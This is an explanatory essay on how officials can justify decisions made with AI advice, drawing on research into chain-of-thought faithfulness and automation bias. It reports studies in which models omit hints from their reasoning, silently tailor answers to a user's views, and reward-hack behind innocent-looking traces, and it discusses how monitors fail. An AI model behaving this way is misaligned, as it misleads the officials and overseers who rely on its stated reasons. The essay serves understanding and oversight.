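# Justifying decisions supported by AI in government and military command

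## What it means to justify a decision that AI helped to make

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate risks, rank cases and draft recommendations, and military staffs use it to help commanders choose a course of action. A person who acts on such a recommendation still has to answer for the decision. Justifying it means giving reasons that show it was lawful and right. AI makes this harder because a system that the person usually did not build and often cannot inspect did part of the work behind the decision.

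Consider a governor whose staff run an AI system for flood emergencies. One evening the system recommends evacuating a river town of 8,000 people before midnight, and she gives the order. In the following weeks, an engineer asks why the model recommended evacuation, including which gauges and rainfall forecast it used and how much weight it gave each. A state legislator asks why the governor believed the model. The owner of a shop that stood empty for a week asks why evacuation was the right thing to do. The model had put the chance of a levee failure at 30%, but citing that figure would not satisfy any of them. The engineer wants to know how the model arrived at that figure, the legislator wants to know why anyone should trust it, and the shop owner could fairly point out that the levee had a 70% chance of holding.

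The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. It also allows for a third kind, which explains an action without favouring it or motivating anyone. In one of its examples, a Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, and an honest Chancellor may act for that reason. A corrupt one may introduce the same tax because it helps her husband's low-sugar drinks company. In the flood example, the levee's weakness is a normative reason to evacuate. The governor's motivating reason was her confidence in a system that correctly predicted last year's flood. The model's weighting of upstream rainfall explains the recommendation, but if she never knew of it, it was not one of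 her reasons.

If the river then crests a metre below the top of the levee, the town stays dry. Given all the facts, nobody needed to leave, but leaving may still have been the only sensible course given what the governor knew at six o'clock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this gap with the philosopher Judith Thomson's case of someone who comes home, flips a light switch and, by a coincidence nobody could have foreseen, causes a flash that burns a neighbour. Many people (though not Thomson) find it hard to accept that this person ought to have left the switch alone. Officials who act before the facts are in can ask for similar understanding, but only up to a point, because a governor usually has time to phone someone and check, while the householder had no reason to check the wiring.

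### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how or why a system produced a given output, while a justification gives the reasons a decision was lawful and right, whatever process produced it. Miller (2017) makes nearly the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, where a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe how anyone reached it.

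The governor can have an explanation of the AI's recommendation without a justification for her order, or the reverse. Suppose engineers trace the recommendation to a single river gauge that read two metres too high because a floating tree had jammed it. Their explanation is complete and accurate, but it shows that the recommendation was not a good reason to evacuate the town. Whether she can still defend the order depends on whether her staff could have caught the fault. Suppose instead that the model is a neural network whose workings nobody can follow, but the state hydrologist's own forecast puts the crest above the levee, the only road out will flood at two in the morning, and the emergency statute allows the governor to order an evacuation. Those facts justify the order regardless of where the suggestion came from.

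Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, applies this separation to credit scoring, using two terms from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery covers how someone arrived at a conclusion, including hunches and biases. The context of justification covers the reasons that person can then give for it. Górski points out that nobody expects a judge to append a record of which neurons fired, yet technical explanations of AI often amount to something similar. He also draws a comparison with expert witnesses. In Polish law, an expert's opinion does not bind the court, and although judges rarely depart from it in practice, they cannot justify a judgment simply by reporting that an expert has decided the matter. By the same reasoning, a bank cannot justify a decision just by saying "the score was low", nor can a governor just by saying "the system recommended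 it".

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) draws the boundary differently. In its account, an explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification includes that explanation and also shows why the decision was right and just. On this view, the governor cannot fully justify her decision by citing the hydrologist's forecast if she had not read it when she signed. The disagreement is over whether the reasons she offers must be the ones she acted on. There is a strong case that they must for human decision-makers, since a respectable reason found afterwards can hide almost any motive, as the corrupt Chancellor shows. But the governor's reasons are things like the forecast, the road and her trust in the system. The arithmetic inside the network was not one of them, so she can give her honest reasons without explaining the network.

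The order is harder to justify when the model's output is nearly all she has. If she has no hydrologist and no time, only the model supports the claim that the levee will probably fail, or even that it might, so she has to show that the model deserved belief. An explanation of the output or a long run of correct forecasts might be enough. She can't cross-examine the model, though, as a court can cross-examine an expert it relies on.

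### Scores and arguments

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into five classes, from hand-coded rules to agents that act on their own. For an official taking advice, the most important difference is between a predictive model, which returns a score, and a language model, which can return a recommendation and an argument for it.

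A predictive model learns from past cases to estimate one thing. A flood model, for example, might use rainfall, soil moisture and gauge heights to estimate a 30% chance of levee failure within a day. People can inspect some of these models. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. This formula multiplies each factor by a coefficient and turns the sum into a probability, and auditors can read the coefficients. Deep neural networks often do better on images and other unstructured data, but even experts cannot follow what they have learned, so users rely on explanations built after the fact. Górski describes one method that assigns each input a share of the result (upstream rainfall contributed 40%) and another that finds a change that would have reversed it (with drier soil, the score would have stayed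 below the alarm level). A popular tool called LIME approximates the complex model with a simple one and explains the simple one. All of these explanations are approximate and not always faithful, meaning that they may not identify what actually produced the output.

Even a fully transparent score does not settle whether to evacuate. Suppose a levee failure would kill about 40 of the people who stayed, and moving hospital patients at night would itself cause one death. If *p* is the chance of failure, evacuation saves lives on balance when 40*p* is greater than 1, which means when *p* is above 2.5%. A score of 30% is well above that threshold, which is the answer the shopkeeper should have been given. But the score does not include either estimate of deaths, or the judgement that a life outweighs a week's trade. The governor has to supply and defend all three.

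A language model takes in text and produces text. Its developer trains it to predict the next word across a very wide range of writing and then adapts it, so the same model can summarise a hearing and assess a flood. Given the gauge readings, the forecast and the county's evacuation plan, it might produce a page recommending evacuation on the grounds that the flood is due to crest at two, there is one road out, and the nursing home needs six hours to evacuate.

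Both kinds can be opaque, and *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) groups the reasons under secrecy, complexity and inscrutability. The company behind COMPAS, a risk score that informs pre-trial detention in the United States, keeps its algorithm secret. Complexity comes from layers of training data, later tuning, filters and interface, which together exceed what any one person can understand. A model is inscrutable when it relates so many variables, with such odd jumps and reversals, that human analysts cannot make sense of the pattern. A state can reduce secrecy by requiring disclosure in its contracts, but that will not make a neural network scrutable. A flood model that the state's own engineers trained may be only inscrutable, while a commercial language model usually has all three problems, since an outside company trained it and the agency can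 neither fully inspect nor control it.

A language model writes what looks like an explanation of its own output. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees this text reflects the real basis of the output, and that its persuasiveness may increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Readable advice can also be plainly wrong, as when New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that employers could legally take a cut of their workers' tips.

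Many language models write both a reasoning trace and stated reasons, which readers easily confuse. The reasoning trace is what the model writes while working on the problem, before it answers. It may run to many pages and include false starts, such as a plan to evacuate only the low streets, abandoned because the hospital has a single access road. The stated reasons are what the model gives its reader to support the answer, perhaps in four paragraphs that don't mention the abandoned plan. Neither text is a direct record of the network's computation, and experiments are needed to test whether either one represents it faithfully.

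Stated reasons can help the governor even when they are unfaithful to how the model reached its recommendation. For example, a deputy with a map can check in ten minutes whether the only road floods at two. If it does, that helps to justify the evacuation even if the model didn't rely on it. A bare score gives the governor nothing comparable to check. The danger is that the stated reasons may leave out important considerations, which nobody can then check.

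### Advice and automated decisions

All of this assumes that the governor makes the decision herself. AI advice is a recommendation, score, ranking or draft that a human is free to accept or reject, whereas an automated decision takes effect with no meaningful human involvement. The flood system is advising the governor if it gives her the evidence and she has an hour to think, but the decision is automated if the system sends an evacuation order to every phone in town once the score passes 25%. Most of the difficult cases fall between these two, such as when the governor has four minutes, no second forecast and a staff who have never seen her reject the system's advice.

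Some legal rules therefore apply even when a human signs the decision. European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read that broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Górski reports it, the agency's score can count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Similarly, a 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) treats a federal use of AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety, with or without human oversight. It presumes that safety-critical functions of emergency services are high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. The memorandum binds federal agencies but not states.

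OMB's inventory for 2025, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI in federal agencies, 445 of them high-impact. *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (Government Executive, 2026) gives 56 reporting agencies and a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses the year before. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) gives 41 agencies and growth of 69%, which implies a larger total for 2024. The inventory somewhat overstates how much these agencies use AI for advice, because it includes chatbots and text summarisers, and only 1,818 of the uses had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (Global Government Forum, 2026). It also leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which do not have to report, so it cannot show how often commanders rely on AI.

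Agencies partly judge for themselves how much their officials rely on a system. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier category, including machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of those cases, the agency said the reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. That may well be true, but an outsider could confirm it only by learning how often agents depart from the ranking and what they look at when they do.

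### Who asks for the reasons

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an official has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official may face consequences. Publishing the flood model's source code would not be enough to make the governor accountable, because no particular forum would be questioning the governor about it. Four audiences question officials, and they want different things.

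Superiors can countermand an order, discipline the person who gave it or take the system out of use. A battalion commander answers to a brigade commander, and the governor's emergency director answers to the governor. The governor has no direct superior; the closest equivalent is a legislative committee, which can summon her. Superiors and such committees mostly want to know why the decision-maker believed the advice, including who had tested the system and whether anyone on the staff disagreed. Courts decide whether an order was legal, and can strike it down or find the state liable for it. A judge will want to see what legal power the governor had and what evidence was in front of her that evening, which is hard to show later if nobody wrote it down.

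The people affected by a decision can obey or refuse it, and they can contest it afterwards. OMB requires federal agencies to offer them timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". They need reasons they can act on, which Górski finds is where technical explanations are weakest. For example, a resident can act on a warning that the river will top the levee at about two, but not on an explanation that upstream rainfall contributed 40% of the score.

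The public can vote the governor out, and journalists can make her explain herself on camera. Lazar argues that explanations of governing power are owed primarily to this wider community, because its authorisation gives officials the right to govern. If nobody can tell whether the governor stayed within her powers, the rest of the community has a complaint even though a family she rightly moved out of danger may not. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables by a secret draw and keeps no record, so that none of them can prove any authority to issue a fine. His standard is fairly modest. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to work out that officials are using their power legitimately, and an account of the decision system as a whole is often enough. Even this standard is hard to meet for a military command that keeps its systems classified.

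Voters also need to know whom to blame. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) treats this as separate from understanding the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind a decision. If a governor signs an evacuation order without explaining it, residents know who is responsible but not why they had to leave. If a government does nothing more than have an official sign each AI recommendation, voters will know who is responsible for each decision but not why it was made.

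## Whether a model's stated reasons show how it reached its advice

Before passing on a system's reasons, an official needs to know whether they are what actually led to its output. This is fairly easy to investigate with a predictive model, because anyone with access can change an input, rerun the model and see what happens to the score. A language model writes its reasons in prose, and checking whether that prose is accurate takes an experiment.

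### What moved a risk score

A welfare office might use a model to score claims from 0 to 100 for fraud risk and send any claim above 50 to an investigator. One claimant scores 60, based only on her income and address. Her score would be 10 with neither input, 30 with income alone, and 20 with address alone.

Shapley attribution is the usual way to divide the credit among the inputs. The economist Lloyd Shapley invented it to divide a coalition's gains among its members. The method adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one raises the score, and averages the results over every possible order.

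| Order | Points from income | Points from address |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 | 30 |
| Address first | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

Income adds 20 points on its own and address adds 10, but together they add 50, for a rise from 10 to 60. Because the inputs interact, the amount each one adds depends on the order in which they are added. The method splits the extra 20 points evenly, so income gets 30 and address gets 20. Two inputs require four runs of the model. Thirty inputs would require about a billion, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

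A model can't run without an address, so the analyst substitutes values from other claimants, and the result depends on which claimants the analyst chooses. If the analyst compares the claimant only with people at similar addresses, the starting score is 20 instead of 10, income gets all of the remaining 40 points and address gets none. Both attributions are correct, so an office accused of targeting a neighbourhood could publish the second one without giving a false number.

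Neither attribution shows whether 60 was the right score. If investigators had concentrated on her district for ten years, the model's training records would contain more fraud there partly because people had looked harder for it, and address would still get its 20 points. To discover the problem, the office would need evidence from outside the model, such as results from investigating randomly chosen claimants.

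A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, usually the smallest one, that would have led to a different outcome. With a typical address this claimant would have scored 30, and with a typical income 20, so either change would have kept her case from going to the investigator. Both statements are true, so the office has to choose which one to give her, and the one about her address is much more embarrassing. Counterfactuals can be useful to someone who wants to know what to do differently, although this claimant can't reasonably be expected to move house to lower her fraud score. They show where the model's boundary between outcomes lies but, like Shapley values, they don't show whether that boundary is in the right place.

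### Planting a hint

To test whether a language model's account of its reasoning is faithful, researchers usually add something to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then check whether the account mentions it. For example, they ask a multiple-choice chemistry question and record the answer. Then they ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then search the reasoning trace, usually called the chain of thought, for any mention of the professor. If the trace contains only chemical reasons for choosing C, it is unfaithful.

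Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they put biasing features into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, and found that these swayed models whose written reasoning never mentioned them. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after half the reasoning is removed, that half probably did little to produce it. The effect varied greatly between tasks, and according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), faithfulness seemed to fall as models became larger and more capable.

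Those experiments came before current reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran the hint test on two of these models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The written reasoning was longer when it omitted the hint than when it mentioned it, so lack of space didn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the written reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement then stopped.

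Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. On average, the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and Young's rate for it was 74.8%, nearly double the 2025 figure. He attributes the difference to blunter hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so the higher rate should not be read as a big improvement. A second method of marking his 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. A supplier's claim that its model is "90% faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier also describes the hints and the marking.

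Acknowledgment rates varied with the kind of hint. Traces acknowledged a hint about illicit access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that the model had given the same answer before 35.5% of the time. The two lower rates are a concern for an office, where the most common improper influences on a recommendation are probably a senior person's opinion and the office's previous decision.

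Commercial models have the same problem. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that wrong hints in medical tests led Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to the wrong answer in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of its cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

### Hints in the files

A county government's mailbox will contain many hints about its users' preferences, even though nobody planted them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on contested questions, including a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received evidence of the user's leanings, such as liberal or conservative, in a profile, emails, Slack messages, personal notes or browsing history. The researchers tested every model with this evidence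 in the user's message and again with a tool returning it, as happens when an assistant searches a mailbox. The evidence either stated the preference in a summary or left the model to infer it from the raw documents.

Answers followed the user's preference in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the evidence of that preference arrived. Some might have matched it anyway, since the researchers had checked only that the model took no firm position without the evidence. They then looked in the trace for any statement that the model was tailoring its answer. For all 15 models, such statements were less common when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less common when the model had to infer it. The share of all cases in which a model tailored its answer with no such statement in the trace was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with the tool than with the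 user's message.

Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably fix the problem. The instruction narrowed that gap on seven models and widened it on four. On several of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common for preferences in the user's message. A second AI system did not detect tailoring well either. Given a tailored and an untailored transcript, it rated the tailored one as more suspicious 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

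This failure should worry officials most. A county executive asks for advice on the refugee vote, and the assistant reads her email and repeats her own opinion to her with arguments for it. She may then sincerely tell the board that an independent analysis supported her.

A model's reasoning trace is more trustworthy on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs to write it down to get the answer. A model probably needs to do this to plan a timetable for moving 900 hospital patients in 40 ambulances. It probably doesn't need to when advising on whether to admit refugees, because it can settle on a side at once and then fill the trace with arguments. The same paper cites work showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

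### From the trace to the stated reasons

Most officials never see the trace, only the stated reasons, which mentioned the hint far less often in Young's experiment. A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, and there is little reason to discuss sources when answering a multiple-choice question, but the method alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

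Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, compared models' traces with their stated reasons without planting anything. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas, chosen because no option was clearly better, and let each model answer in its own words. They then separated the trace from the stated reasons and cross-examined the model on both.

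The questions are based on work by the philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors, who sorted everyday arguments into types and listed the critical questions that could defeat each type. For example, someone might argue from consequences that evacuating a town will save lives. The critical questions are how likely that is and what harm the evacuation would do. Someone might also argue from an established rule, such as a county plan that requires evacuation when the forecast exceeds a certain level. The questions are then whether the rule covers this case and whether the case is an exception.

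An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the main type of argument in each text and adapted the questions for that type to the dilemma. The model under test answered them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then marked whether its answers were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. In 89.6% of cases, the two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed, and a human reviewer settled the rest.

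Most of the models defended themselves well. The judges recorded at least one outright failure in 18.2% of the marked defences, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Llama 3.3, accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. GPT-5.4 failed only 1% of the time. In weak defences, the model often kept qualifying its claim under questioning until the claim no longer supported the verdict. Its answers were rarely irrelevant or false. Models defended their traces slightly better than their stated reasons, although the stated reasons were written for a reader and the traces were working notes. The difference was 0.8 to 3.2 points out of 100 in the answers to individual questions.

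The most important result for an official is that models often used a different type of argument in their stated reasons than in their trace. Among the eight models with a readable trace, the type differed in 20.5% to 42% of dilemmas, with Llama the highest. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of traces but 16% of stated reasons, while arguments that weigh an action against a value fell from 72% to 67%. Someone who read only the stated reasons would therefore overestimate how far the advice rested on predicted outcomes.

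The 20% figure should be treated with caution for several reasons. Claude did all the sorting into types with no second judge to check it, and many moral arguments mix values with consequences, so a small shift in emphasis can change the label. The comparison covers only eight models because GPT-5.4 encrypts its trace. For Claude and Gemini, the "trace" was a summary generated by the provider, which can misrepresent the original reasoning. Llama often did not follow the required format, so the judges sometimes treated its whole first reply as the trace. The traces' slight advantage may also come from the procedure, because a model saw both texts when defending its trace but only one when defending its stated reasons. The dilemmas all came from a single set that included no political or clinical deliberation.

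Justifying a decision with a different reason from the one that led to it isn't always a fault. A governor might order an evacuation because the county plan requires it and then tell residents that it will save lives, and both could be good reasons. But a resident who wanted to contest the order would argue about the forecast, even though the governor had based the order on the plan.

Whether an agency can make this comparison itself depends on its supplier. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI deliberately releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic can return the raw trace. But Henselmans and colleagues got only a summary from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an agency would do well to check what the particular model it is buying returns.

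### Training that hides the shortcuts

The obvious remedy for bad reasoning in a trace is to penalise it in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of Argon or any other released model, that involved reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. The run's penalty for shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its trace.

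During the run, mentions of shortcuts in the trace fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the signs roughly reflect the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Mentions stayed about constant in a comparable run without the trace visible, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

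One small run would not prove much, but other experiments have had similar results. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites one in which penalising bad reasoning produced models that cheated behind harmless-looking traces, and another in which penalising particular words led models to reason in a kind of code. Traces can also mislead when the penalty is not aimed at them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training models with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. The models still learned to cheat, while their traces described an honest attempt at the problem.

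An agency could cause the same problem even with good intentions. Suppose a contractor tunes a benefits assistant so that its trace never mentions a claimant's nationality. The assistant may then ignore nationality, or it may still use it without mentioning it, and the trace would look the same in both cases.

### Checking the argument on its merits

People can sometimes check a model's argument for themselves, as the governor's deputy could with a map of the evacuation road. This is enough, however the model reached its advice, when they can verify the stated facts without the model and those facts justify the decision. If a model recommends closing a bridge because a cable has lost a third of its strands, an engineer can count them, and that much damage is a reason to close the bridge almost regardless of what the model left out.

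Many recommendations can't be judged by checking the stated reasons alone. A model might favour a road contractor for its low price and good references, both accurate, but leave out that the firm missed its last three deadlines. Checking the argument line by line would find no errors.

Checking a model's stated reasons on their merits works least well when an office chooses a few cases out of many. For example, a tax office that can audit 50 of the 5,000 firms in its area might ask a language model to pick them, with a paragraph of reasons for each. The model's stated reasons for picking one restaurant are that it filed late and takes most of its payments in cash, and an auditor confirms both. But if 400 other firms also filed late and deal in cash, those reasons don't explain why the model picked this one. It may have done so because of the owner's surname. Each of the 50 paragraphs might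 pass such a check even if the list as a whole was discriminatory. The auditor would see the pattern only by comparing the chosen firms with similar firms that the model passed over.

Officials also have to allow for how easily these models produce arguments. A simple precaution is to ask the same model for the best case for the opposite decision. If that case is as good as the first, the quality of the argument is no longer evidence for the advice. The official would then be trusting the model's choice between the two arguments, and the stated reasons may not show what determined that choice.

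A flawed argument doesn't show that the advice is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that even in school mathematics, models often reach the right answer with invalid written reasoning, and more often as the problems get harder. An official who finds a flaw in the argument needs another justification, but the conclusion may still be sound. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) has AI checkers locate the first error in a physics argument, and treats this as a separate task from detecting that the argument contains an error. An agency that plans to have one AI system check another's reasons should want to know how well the checker does both.

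### What interpretability research can add

Interpretability researchers study the numerical activity inside a model as it processes text, and can look there for influences that the model's stated reasons omit. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a piece of information in that activity, such as whether the model is relying on a hint. More ambitious tools try to describe the activity in words.

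As of late 2026, tools for interpreting a model's internal activity don't give officials an explanation they can rely on. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three of these tools in *Would this change your answer?* One answers questions about the activity, another describes it in prose, and the third breaks it into labelled features. The researchers gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.

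This was surprising because the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide a particular secret and then tried to uncover it. Behaviour that nobody planted seems harder to explain. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The output of the tool that writes prose included an explicit statement of cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the change made a difference. The study covered two fairly small models and did not let the tools alter the network's activity, so it doesn't rule out better results from other methods.

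Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied three open-weight models and found that success in analysing their internals did not carry over to monitoring them, or the reverse. When the models looked for security flaws in software, probes and internal interventions gave evidence of information that influenced the output, but a monitor given the correct answer did no better than always guessing the more common result. When the researchers added a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven different internal analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

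The Karvonen study may be most useful to a government office for its method of establishing the facts, which was to change the prompt and rerun the model. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed what a piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". In another, they traced a model's willingness to help an employee evade safety review to a line in its standing instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Each investigation cost about one or two dollars.

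An agency could test its own advice in a similar way. The county executive's staff could remove her emails, ask about the refugee vote 30 times, and see how often the recommendation changed. The tax office could alter the restaurant owner's surname. Like the welfare office's counterfactual, this tests what the system does instead of relying on its description of itself. The test requires the same version of the model and the complete prompt, including any documents the model retrieved. It reveals only the influences that somebody thought to test, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that even their most compelling explanations may be partly wrong or miss an important cause.

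Reruns and probes may become more important if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays September press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual sequence of written steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines experimental models that reason without words. On mathematics problems, monitors that read an ordinary written trace could detect reliance on a hint as well as a probe could, because the hinted answer didn't fit the working. The wordless models had no such trace. Translating their internal steps into text and training monitors on it closed the gap for mathematics but not for general question answering, which is closer to what most officials ask of these systems.

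## How officials, officers and the public respond to explanations

A model's stated reasons affect what officials decide, whether or not those reasons reflect how the model reached its advice. A useful explanation leads people to accept more of the good advice and less of the bad. If it leads them to accept more of both, it has raised their confidence without improving their judgement. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects if they record only trust, or only how often people took the advice.

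Suppose a benefits officer receives 100 recommendations to approve or refuse a claim, and 80 of them are right.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| With explanations | 72 | 15 | 77 |
| Accepting everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |

With explanations she makes seven more correct decisions, but she also accepts three-quarters of the wrong advice instead of half. An agency that tracked only her accuracy would miss this and call the explanations a success. Her accuracy rose because she accepted more of the advice and most of it was right. She would have done even better by accepting all of it without reading it. If a change in the benefit rules then cut the system's accuracy to 40%, she would make 60 correct decisions without explanations and only 51 with them.

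### Automation bias and selective adherence

Researchers test for automation bias in two ways. Some present the same advice as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert, and check whether people defer more to the algorithm. Others give wrong advice to people who could detect the error, and count how many follow it. The results can differ because an official who approves any advice, whether from a consultant or a computer, would show no extra deference to the algorithm in the first test but would still follow the wrong advice in the second.

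Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, compared algorithmic with human advice in three Dutch experiments, with 605 participants in the first, 904 in the second and 1,345 civil servants in the third. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts, and they did not defer more to the algorithm in any of the experiments. The second experiment found selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits one's prior views. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

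The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, relying partly on a risk algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result might not hold at other times.

Language models could make selective adherence worse, because they may tailor advice to the user's opinions. The county executive whose assistant had read her emails would then get the advice she was most inclined to follow.

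Officials who reject algorithmic advice do not necessarily show better judgement than those who follow it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence that police follow incorrect advice even when they don't have to. American judges regularly depart from the advice they receive, but usually for the worse. A high rate of overrides could therefore mean that officials are correcting errors or introducing new ones.

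The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which studied real decisions by child abuse hotline workers who saw a risk score for each family. Some scores were wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow those than the correct ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare each score with the caller's report.

### When an explanation helps people catch errors

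Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked online workers to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

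One likely reason is that checking an explanation takes effort, while its mere presence suggests that the system is competent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested the role of effort in five studies, in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Their over-reliance on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to check, and how much a correct answer paid. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them was much easier than solving the maze. Anyone can see in a few seconds whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall.

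Some government decisions are fairly easy to check. If a system recommends refusing a claim because the claimant's savings exceed the limit, and cites page three of her bank statement, an officer can verify the reason in a minute. If it recommends refusal because her "overall pattern of spending is inconsistent with her declared income", checking could take a morning, and a busy officer will probably accept or reject the recommendation on instinct. An explanation that attributes 20 points of a fraud score to her address is worse still, because the officer could confirm the arithmetic and still know no more about whether the claimant had committed fraud.

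*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance on AI, while having to answer to other people reduced it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs push people to verify the output independently. According to that review, explanations that are simplistic or demand a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Simplifying a difficult explanation therefore doesn't always help. For example, "High risk because of financial history" is easy to read but contains no details that an officer could check.

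Expertise matters most for noticing what an explanation leaves out. An officer may find the savings on page three, but she must already know the rule that exempts them to notice that the model did not apply it.

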